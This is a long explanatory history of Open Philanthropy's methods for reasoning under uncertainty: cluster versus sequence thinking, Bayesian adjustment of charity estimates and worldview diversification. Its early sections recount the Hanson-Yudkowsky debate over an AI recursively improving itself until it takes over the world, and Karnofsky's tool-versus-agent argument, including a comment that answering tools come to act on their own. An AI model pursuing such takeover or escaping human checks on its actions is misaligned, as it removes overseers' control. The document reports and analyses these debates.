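# Cluster thinking, worldview diversification and the long-form AI risk report

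## AI risk arguments before 2014 and the ideas needed to follow the story

Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation in San Francisco that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Between 2014 and 2023 its staff developed a way of reasoning about very uncertain questions, used it to divide a large charitable budget, and published a series of long reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The reports concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They cover when such AI might arrive, how it might affect economic growth and whether it might take power away from people. The staff split each question into parts, estimated the parts and stated their own probabilities for the answer. Research groups, governments and AI companies now publish similar documents.

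Before long-form reports appeared, writers on the dangers of AI mostly wrote essays and blog posts. Two claims about the reports need testing. The first is that they replaced essays as the standard form of analysis in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The second is that they made forecasts better calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities came closer to how often things happen, and didn't just change the tone of the forecasts.

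### The people and organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working at a hedge fund when they tried to find out which charities help the most people for the least money. Karnofsky told the story in an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Charities and foundations would not tell the two men much, and nobody seemed to have compared clean water with malaria bed nets, for example. In 2007 they left the fund and started GiveWell, which publishes detailed research and recommends charities with strong evidence behind them.

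A few years later they met Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple planned to give away billions through their foundation, Good Ventures, and had the same trouble finding advice. GiveWell set up a project for donors like them, GiveWell Labs, which grew into Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the two organisations have in some ways opposite philosophies. GiveWell looks for proven programmes that its staff can fully justify online, while Open Philanthropy looks for risky, long-term projects that other funders would not fund. By early 2018 Open Philanthropy was giving between $100 million and $200 million a year.

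The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000. The idea for it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the first AI much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity unless its designers took extraordinary care over its goals. Yudkowsky wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, which was a group blog before 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on it. The website LessWrong opened that year and became the home of his "Sequences", several hundred linked posts on how to think clearly. Many of its readers also took part in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Some of GiveWell's supporters belonged to the same movement, so donors repeatedly asked GiveWell what it thought of the institute.

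### A debate about an intelligence explosion

In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* with his co-blogger Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their posts make up most of a 730-page ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the scenario they disputed, as the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarised it, an AI builds a smarter AI, which builds a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reprints, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities could design better machines than people can.

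Hanson began with a thought experiment in which a company named UberTool tells investors that it has tools that improve one another, and that it will keep improving them in private until it can dominate most industries. The gains would be so vast that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. This argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion, for example, has an expected value of $10 million. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

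Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a historical comparison. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never came close to displacing anyone, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

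Later that November Hanson wrote out the argument he took Yudkowsky to be making. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts.
2. A mind that works on improving itself, and has no arbitrary limit on its capacity, can probably continue indefinitely, and it gets faster at this as it gets smarter.
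3. Other things equal, then, machine intelligence grows faster than a human brain does.
4. Whatever its starting point, the faster-growing system eventually wins.
5. If its advantage in growth is large enough, a single computer could go from below human level to world domination in a few days.

The "few days" at the end is the only quantity in the chain. Yudkowsky preferred to illustrate the point with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, its distance x plotted against time is a straight line (dx/dt = k). If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the line becomes an exponential curve (dx/dt = kx). A true mathematical explosion, in which x reaches infinity in a finite time, needs stronger feedback, such as dx/dt = kx^a with a greater than 1. If a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Much of the disagreement is about the size of a. Hanson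 answered that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up while diminishing returns hold them back, and that the combined result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against early diminishing returns largely from biology. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their brains are very different. He also thought that human reasoning has so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson did not see how that followed, and replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His reply is fair, because a list of flaws shows that improvements exist but not how hard they are to find.

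A disagreement about method lay behind this. The EA Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives the standard example of a team designing a school curriculum. To predict how long the work will take, the team can study the details of this curriculum and these designers (the inside view) or look up how long similar projects took past teams (the outside view). The outside view is often more accurate for such tasks. The LessWrong essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished.

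Hanson took an outside view of all of history and counted about four times when growth suddenly jumped to a faster rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On that pattern, another jump would be substantially overdue within a century, and the economy might then double every week to every month. His forecast did not involve a single machine seizing everything. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

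Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems that resemble past problems. He wrote that when something is understood as exactly as a moon rocket, one can calculate the result from the parts. When something is new, he argued, people who look to the record only end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. The best available method is then a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose conclusions where one side has much more support. He was willing to say that progress would speed up, but not that a doubling time would halve. He therefore left numbers out of his posts partly on principle. He had once extrapolated computing power to predict when human-level machines would arrive, and had come to think the exercise silly.

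Without numbers, the claim of a fast rise could shift. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In his closing list of positions, he wrote that the argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson took the claim to be growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it would take some years to reach a critical point, and that the AI would then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired advanced nanotechnology and more afterwards.

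The two men debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reported that the audience vote went from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in his own, and added that contrarians usually win such events. He still thought the subject needed the formal models of growth economics, and argued this in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky moved some way towards this in 2013 with a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, whose last chapter is titled "An Open Problem".

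### Credences, calibration and timelines

In the 2008 debate, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. These figures are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Two people can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

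Calibration is the test of whether credences deserve trust. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, about seven of them should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Forecasters also need more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

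The figures from 2008 were almost impossible to check by this standard, because they concerned one event with no date. Even a clear outcome would be much stronger evidence in one direction than the other. If the sudden leap happened, it would favour a forecaster who had said 10% over one who had said 1% by a factor of ten, whereas if it never happened, that would favour the 1% forecaster by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90).

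AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, usually expressed as a probability for each year. In 2008 they were much coarser. Hanson listed as a point of agreement that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. He guessed that computer emulations of human brains would come first, in about two to six decades.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

GiveWell (2010) told its readers that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky then debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and they made the exchange public (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

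Karnofsky began by restating the institute's case, because he knew of no short, complete statement of it. In his summary, the institute held that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), far smarter than people in every relevant way, might arrive in the next 20 to 100 years. It would probably try to maximise a "utility function", a formal measure of what it counts as good, and humans would be unable to stop it. Unless its designers took great care, that function would clash with what humans want. The institute concluded that the world needed a theory of how to make an AGI "Friendly". Karnofsky made three main objections.

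He thought that even an AI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous. He would put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched it on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof of its safety and found no fault. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

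The institute had also overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that AGI could too. A tool that powerful could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent.

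Finally, Karnofsky found the scenario "conjunctive", meaning that many separate things all had to be true. The probability that they are all true is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Six things at 80% each give about 26%. In an early exception to the essay style, the physicist Nielsen had applied this kind of calculation to the Singularity, the transformation that was supposed to follow an intelligence explosion. He gave one range of probabilities for a reasonable sceptic and another for a reasonable enthusiast. Karnofsky, without any such calculation, put the chance that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his other 90% figure, the one about disaster, so his numbers rested on intuition about as much as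 the ones he was criticising.

He also criticised the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements or concrete achievements, although its supporters seemed to believe in its superior rationality. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this use of expected value, and his reasons became part of what he later called cluster thinking.

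Karnofsky asked for a clear written answer. He promised to read up to 50,000 words that the institute had officially approved, and said that better endorsements or achievements might also change his mind. He suggested that the institute build something harmless but objectively impressive, preferably something it could sell, so that the world could test its abilities. He did not ask for a quantitative model or a probability on each step.

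Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or, where they were wrong, ones the institute had never answered in clear argumentative writing. He put the tool question among these. Readers discussed that question in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One argued that a tool could give people a plan so complicated that they carried it out without understanding it. A systems administrator wrote that any script that answers questions reliably soon gets permission to act by itself, because checking every answer is tedious. This objection is stronger than it may look, because it assumes nothing about the software's goals. By September 2012 Muehlhauser had published a longer reply, as had Yudkowsky, who would later quarrel with Open Philanthropy over its reports.

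Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had previously assumed experts in the relevant field had good reasons for their lack of concern, perhaps the tool-agent distinction. After getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they responded to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no such field of experts existed, and he began to advocate funding work on AI risk.

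## 2011 to 2014: sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In 2012, supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even at tiny odds. He had already published his main reply in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), where he criticised donors who multiply rough guesses together, see no reason to think the result is too high rather than too low, and treat it as the value of the donation.

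One of his examples came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. A published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.40. Crouch argued in 2010 that even if one deworming charity wasted the 26% of its budget that it spent on other things, the cost would rise only to $4.60, so donors didn't need to look into that other spending. Karnofsky objected that such reasoning gives a wild guess the same weight as a well-tested figure, and gives charities no reason to be open about their results.

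### The Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky compared the problem to choosing between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would pick the one with 200 reviews. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores only 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

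The imaginary reviews work as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence about a particular case. Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked it out for him. Suppose that the values of possible donations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. Someone then estimates the value of one donation at x, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation e. The adjusted value is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

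adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

For example, a prior might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 1,000 might have a standard error of 1,000. The top line is 1 + 1,000/1,000,000, or 1.001, and the bottom line is 1.000001. Dividing them gives about 1.001, so an estimate a thousand times the prior mean raises it by about 0.1%. If the estimate were as precise as the prior, with a standard error of 1, the answer would be 500.5.

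The formula also gave Karnofsky an answer to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people. If the prior's mean is 0 and the claimed value and its error both equal X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so bigger threats count for less. Donors who sense a problem often assume a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. This feels very cautious, but it leaves an expected value of 0.0001X, which grows with X. For a claim of one million, that is 100, whereas the formula gives about one millionth.

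Karnofsky didn't recommend putting numbers into the formula, because he thought people could rarely quantify a prior for charities or the error in an estimate, and that a rough calculation could be less accurate than an honestly stated intuition. He also didn't object to maximising expected value as a goal, though several readers thought he did. Amodei explained in the comments that the problem was using it as a working method. He compared this to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but unworkable.

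*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, welcomed the argument as a reason not to treat a rough guess that some futuristic technology will destroy the world like a well-established probability of an asteroid strike. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) later counted it among the proposed solutions to the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, because it often ranks first through an error in its favor.

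### The dispute over the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates and said his organisation already did so informally, but he disagreed about the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. Ord thought neither it nor the log-normal distribution suited cases like Pascal's mugging.

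*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* develops the objection at length. Under Karnofsky's prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Yet the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones, which would be practically impossible under a normal prior. Shulman also offered a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a decent chance of a long future, some efforts to protect it must be immensely cost-effective. A normal prior rules out such efforts, so anyone who holds it should conclude, solely from a belief about charities, that humanity is doomed.

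Fatter tails make extremely effective charities more likely. Under one power law discussed in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The charities in the second group are a thousand times rarer but do a hundred times as much good, so fairly modest evidence could be enough to favour them.

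How much the fat tail matters depends on the quality of the estimate. If the prior is a power law of the same shape that starts at 1 and has a mean of 3, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 raises the expected value only to about 3.03, so the fat tail makes almost no difference. With an error of 100, the same estimate raises it to about 970, whereas the normal prior used earlier still gives only 1.1. Karnofsky was therefore right about estimates that are little better than guesses, but his critics correctly objected that using a normal prior would also mean disregarding good evidence.

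Karnofsky's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) took a similar position. He wrote that the shape of the prior wasn't essential as long as the estimate carried almost no information, and that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause for donors. He also said that readers had misunderstood his prior, which described the expected value a well-informed person would assign to an action, not how well the action might turn out. Out of 100 investments by a naive investor, he would expect several to make enormous gains but each one to lose money on average.

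The choice of prior remained a matter of judgement, because nobody had the data to show how widely charities differed in cost-effectiveness. David Barry, a reader of the 2011 post, assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described the best 5% of charities working on a disease. If the middle 95% of all the charities working on that disease differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they differed by a factor of only 10, the figure would be $260.

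### The 2014 essay

In June 2014 Karnofsky tried again with less mathematics, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, people use a single model to decide. They break the decision into key questions, make their best guess at each, and accept whatever the guesses together imply. In cluster thinking, people look at the decision from several separate perspectives, draw a conclusion from each, and weigh those conclusions against one another. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude generalization such as "plans like this one usually go badly".

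The weight of each perspective depends on its robustness, which is how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and reflection. Karnofsky illustrated the idea with two ways to win $100. One is a fair coin flip. The other is an investment in a little-known business that the investor gives a 50% chance of success, after rounding down to be cautious. Both have an expected value of $50. An hour of research could easily change that estimate for the business but would not change it for the coin.

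Cluster thinking limits the weight given to an uncertain perspective, however large the numbers it produces. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Karnofsky often combined this with "regression to normality", his term for the principle that the stranger an argument's practical implications, the more robust it has to be before anyone acts on it. One way to apply this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives.

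Karnofsky did not claim his ideas were original, and he credited several earlier writers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. Luke Muehlhauser had written about combining several models and then adjusting the result. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, had compared many weak arguments with one relatively strong argument, and Nick Beckstead, another former employee, had proposed using common sense as a prior. Karnofsky also credited Brian Tomasik's writing on cost-effectiveness and a post by Paul Christiano, *Beware Brittle Arguments*.

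### A vaccine charity and a space charity

The GiveWell essay compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, converting space colonisation into an equivalent number of lives. They then reduce both estimates for every doubt that comes to mind.

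| Reason for the discount | Vaccine charity | Space charity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain costs, evidence or calculation | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
| Less favourable expert opinion | none | 80% |
| Weaker track record of similar charities | none | 95% |
| Share of the original estimate left | 25% | 0.0125% |

The space charity's estimate is discounted far more heavily, but it still comes out ahead if its original figure is more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. Suppose the vaccine charity's estimate starts at one life per $1,000 and falls to one per $4,000. The space charity then needs an original figure above two lives per dollar. It easily reaches ten if colonisation is worth 10¹⁶ lives and $1 million raises the odds of colonisation by one in a billion. Nobody can check either input, and a slightly bolder guess about the future population would cancel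 any further discount.

A cluster thinker considers the same factors and reaches the opposite decision. The estimate for the vaccine charity is good and fairly reliable, which counts strongly in its favour. The estimate for the space charity is higher, but this adds only limited support. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the track record of similar charities all favour vaccines. Karnofsky had a fair amount of confidence in each of these signs, and the huge estimate for space can't outweigh them.

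### The arguments for cluster thinking

Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it leads to more accurate beliefs. His first worry about sequence thinking was that a single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a calculation. Robin Hanson had listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and had given each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the correct probability for one of them was one in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky thought that finding such errors would usually push people back towards conventional choices. That is reasonable when a conclusion depends on every proposition being true, but less so when an outcome can come about in several ways, because leaving one out makes the estimate too low.

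He also pointed to the success of combined forecasts. The statistician Nate Silver had reported that groups tend to forecast better than individuals, and that good forecasters worry when their answer differs sharply from everyone else's. In a forecasting system, a component that disagrees with the others by a factor of 10¹⁰ probably has a coding error. But Silver's forecasters could compare their methods with thousands of known results. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in the comments that people choosing between charities generally have no such data. The evidence is also about predicting events, and it supports averaging probabilities more directly than it supports limiting how much the stakes can count.

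Karnofsky then asked readers to imagine a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. The person can't fix this by discounting the argument, because they would be choosing the discount while drunk. A firm limit on strange and drastic actions would help, especially if the person had set it while sober. But cluster thinkers usually judge how robust a perspective is while they are weighing it, and an overconfident person can overrate robustness as easily as a probability.

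Karnofsky's remaining main argument concerned effects that nobody has thought of, which a model can't include. He expected them to account for most of a donation's impact. He believed that expert opinion often predicts which way the missing arguments will point, and that following ordinary morality tends to bring unexpected good results. This is plausible, and it explains why he distrusted arguments that a large speculative benefit justifies a clear and immediate harm. He supported the argument with general observation rather than a count of cases.

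### Why Karnofsky wanted more sequence thinking

Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking even more than it needed more cluster thinking, though readers often remember the essay as a case against explicit models. He thought cluster thinking was better for the final choice between known options, and sequence thinking for most of the work that comes before it.

Sequence thinking lets people follow an argument to a conclusion that experts would reject and that goes against custom. Karnofsky admitted that he had at first resisted several ideas he later found extremely important, including the large gains from letting workers move between countries and the long-term future community's views on global catastrophic risks. He had taken these ideas for naive chains of logic and underestimated how much research lay behind them. He thought effective altruists gave too little weight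 to what is normal, but that most other people gave it far too much.

An explicit chain is also easier to discuss, because other people can dispute one number in it, whereas a cluster thinker often can't list all the patterns behind a judgement. Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations had probably done more good by exposing disagreements and new questions than by ranking charities. He had also noticed that heavy users of sequence thinking ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable opinions and improve less.

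Sequence thinking has a further advantage for anyone interested in calibration. A sequence thinker has to write down how likely space colonisation is, and that probability can be compared with later events. A cluster thinker can conclude that the vaccine charity is better without estimating it.

A long report can therefore use sequence thinking even when the people who commissioned it use cluster thinking to decide what to do. The report sets out the steps and the numbers, and decision-makers treat its result as one perspective among several. This helps explain Open Philanthropy's later reports on AI, which weighted several anchors to estimate AI timelines (2020) and multiplied the probabilities of six premises about power-seeking AI (2021). When a cluster thinker finds no flaw in an argument but still gives it little weight, Karnofsky advised the other side to reduce the uncertainty by finding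 better support for numbers that both sides already accept and by looking for unrelated arguments with the same conclusion. Such reports do much of this work.

Karnofsky sometimes let sequence thinking decide his actions too. He thought most novel ideas were wrong in their current form but contained something valuable, so it made sense to bet on a few in ways that would test and improve them. He had started GiveWell in this spirit. A large funder could make several such bets at once, even if they rested on contradictory assumptions, and Open Philanthropy later divided its budget partly for this reason.

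### Objections and replies

Helen Toner, later a member of OpenAI's board, commented under the GiveWell essay that cluster thinking can look just like rationalisation, because in both cases a person who loses one argument produces another. Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself, since someone with ten arguments can dismiss the loss of any one of them. He suggested that cluster thinkers re-examine the other nine whenever one fails. Karnofsky agreed that the danger was real and said that he often mistook rationalisation for good judgement and the reverse. His answer was to give such a person's view intermediate weight until he knew more, which is sensible but doesn't make the reasoning easier to check.

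Robert Wiblin worried that cluster thinking could ignore differences in scale. He imagined a donor who believes that the solar system is all there is, gives a space charity top marks for potential impact, and still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The space charity already has top marks, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but in the cases that matter most, and that it might improve the typical result while lowering the average. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that an ideal reasoner might well ignore the discovery too. Neither had data on how donors using the two methods had fared.

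Beckstead gave a more practical example. Suppose the arguments for an action are that refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy, and the argument against it is that it might somehow cause a nuclear meltdown. The meltdown argument is the least certain, but it ought to win. In reply, Karnofsky made his rule more precise. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. This rule gives the right answer about the meltdown if the risk is at least moderately credible. The whole dispute then becomes where "moderately certain" begins, and arguments about AI in 2014 were close to that threshold.

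In the mathematical supplement, Karnofsky proposed combining several models by the same inverse-variance rule as in 2011. Beckstead tried it on two models, one that valued an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and another that valued it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula returned about 1,089. Cotton-Barratt thought that when two models give such different values with so little uncertainty, one of them is badly wrong, and the right response is to find out which. Karnofsky defended the result as reasonable, but conceded that the supplement was far from ready for use in real decisions. He never presented it as proof that cluster thinking works.

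Another weak point is that regression to normality, which guards against clever mistakes, also preserves the mistakes a society has already made. Karnofsky acknowledged that it can encourage conformity with very bad beliefs. His remedy was the division of labour described above, in which some people explore strange ideas until those ideas are robust enough to be given weight.

Shulman questioned whether cluster thinking was needed. He argued that one cause usually looks billions of times better than another only because someone has worked out the maximum possible gains for that cause and not for the other. Saving a child, for example, also affects future generations. A sequence thinker who made the most ambitious case for both causes would find them much closer together. Karnofsky agreed that this would help, but replied that estimates of such indirect effects are wild guesses and can still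 outweigh everything else. He added that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of enormous differences before he considered indirect effects. A single model could in principle include every factor a cluster thinker uses, along with the chance that the model is wrong, but the case for cluster thinking is that people rarely manage to build one.

This makes it hard to draw a boundary between the two styles. Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking was the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares policies by costs and benefits. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that a panel of economists makes the project's final ranking and often departs from the calculated ratios, which he thought looked like cluster thinking. Karnofsky said that pure examples hardly exist. Some people in effective altruism now stretch the term further, saying "sequence thinking"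 when someone dismisses a useful policy because it would achieve nothing without a second, harder success. But a single model could easily include the cases in which the policy helps by itself, so the mistake there is leaving possibilities out of the model.

GiveWell still combines sequence and cluster thinking. In December 2023 it published *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* in response to critics. One of them, Noah Haber, had urged it to rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate to avoid the optimizer's curse, but GiveWell preferred to discount individual inputs. For instance, it counts only 13% of the income gain that a well-known study found from deworming. It also reaffirmed cluster thinking as a defence against factors missing from its models, while keeping the cost-effectiveness estimate as its most important single perspective. Its staff admitted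 that they didn't know whether their discounts brought them closer to the truth, because they almost never observe the true values, and that they had no consistent way to weigh considerations outside the model.

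## 2016 to 2018: worldview diversification and the division of a budget

Cluster thinking helps a donor choose between options, but by 2016 Open Philanthropy also needed a way to divide its money. It was funding work on farm animals, pandemics, AI and criminal justice, and it was hard to say which deserved the next grant. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the foundation was putting substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. A funder who does this doesn't have to decide which worldview is correct.

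A worldview, as Karnofsky used the word, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Uncertainty between worldviews involves facts, morality and method, which are hard to separate. Someone who gives only to proven health charities, for example, might doubt that anyone today can influence the distant future, care less about people who don't exist yet, or distrust calculations built on guesses. Many such donors probably couldn't say which reason matters most to them.

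### The hens example

GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns targeting food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky assumed that this made two years of each hen's life 25% better. A dollar then buys 100 hen life-years (200 × 2 × 0.25) at $0.01 each, so a human life-year costs 10,000 times as much.

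If a human year and a hen year are equally valuable, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If a human year is worth 100 hen years, the campaigns still do 100 times as much. The two causes are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen years. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns achieve nothing. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio lay in the narrow range where the causes are about equally good. One of them is therefore probably far better than the other, and better data on bed nets or cages would not show which.

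If a worldview would make giving 10,000 times as effective, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it 100 times better in expectation, which seems to favor betting everything on that worldview. Investors diversify because losing everything hurts them more than doubling their money helps. A foundation faces no equivalent of bankruptcy if its grants achieve nothing, and Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to accept that risk. He therefore needed reasons other than caution to diversify.

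### The arguments for spreading the money

Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification relied mainly on two conditions. The funder has to be so uncertain that more careful thought about the existing evidence could make any of several worldviews look best. Extra money also has to do less and less good within each worldview. Karnofsky guessed that farm animal welfare and AI risk could each absorb tens of millions of dollars a year, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Cash transfers to poor people were an exception, because they can absorb far more money before returns fall.

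Karnofsky illustrated the effect with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. Suppose a standard budget does 1 unit of good in each ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one. A funder with ten such budgets gets 5 + 9 = 14 units by spreading them across all ten worldviews. Putting all ten budgets into the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument probably fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better. With his own numbers, it fails once the best worldview is more than 9 times as good as each of the others. If it is k times as good, spreading the money evenly yields k + 9 units and concentrating it yields 2k. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, the funder in the example would do the most good by giving the best worldview 10/19 of the money, or about 53%, rather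 than splitting it evenly. This would yield about 15.7 units.

For most moral weights, the hens comparison lies well outside this limit. Karnofsky answered that such calculations don't deserve that much trust. All things considered, he saw the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark" of expected value, and attributed this view to something like cluster thinking. The argument from diminishing returns therefore works only after cluster thinking has reduced the differences in expected value between worldviews.

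Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, doubted that diminishing returns could do much to justify splitting a budget between worldviews. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), she pointed out that people who focus on the long-term future may think it 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. By their standards, a very small chance of improving the future, or simply saving the money, beats any grant that helps people now. Diminishing returns can explain why they fund biosecurity as well as AI safety, but not why they would fund bed nets.

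Karnofsky's second argument avoids the problem by not comparing worldviews on one scale. He imagines them as people with different values who will never agree, and asks what they would promise one another before knowing how rich each would be. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others will fund everyone's most important causes until returns fall sharply. If ten times the money does twice the good, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved, and the others gain a great deal. Karnofsky called this a "veil of ignorance", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls.

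This reasoning doesn't determine which worldviews are included in the agreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy excludes the view that charity begins at home, because it starts from the aim of helping people impartially. That may well be the right choice, but it is a moral judgement that the foundation makes before any fair bargain begins.

Diversification also has option value. Karnofsky expected his views to keep changing, and a foundation needs years to hire specialists and learn a field. A foundation that already has staff in several causes can expand quickly in whichever comes to look best. It can also advise donors who share its general values but not its best guess.

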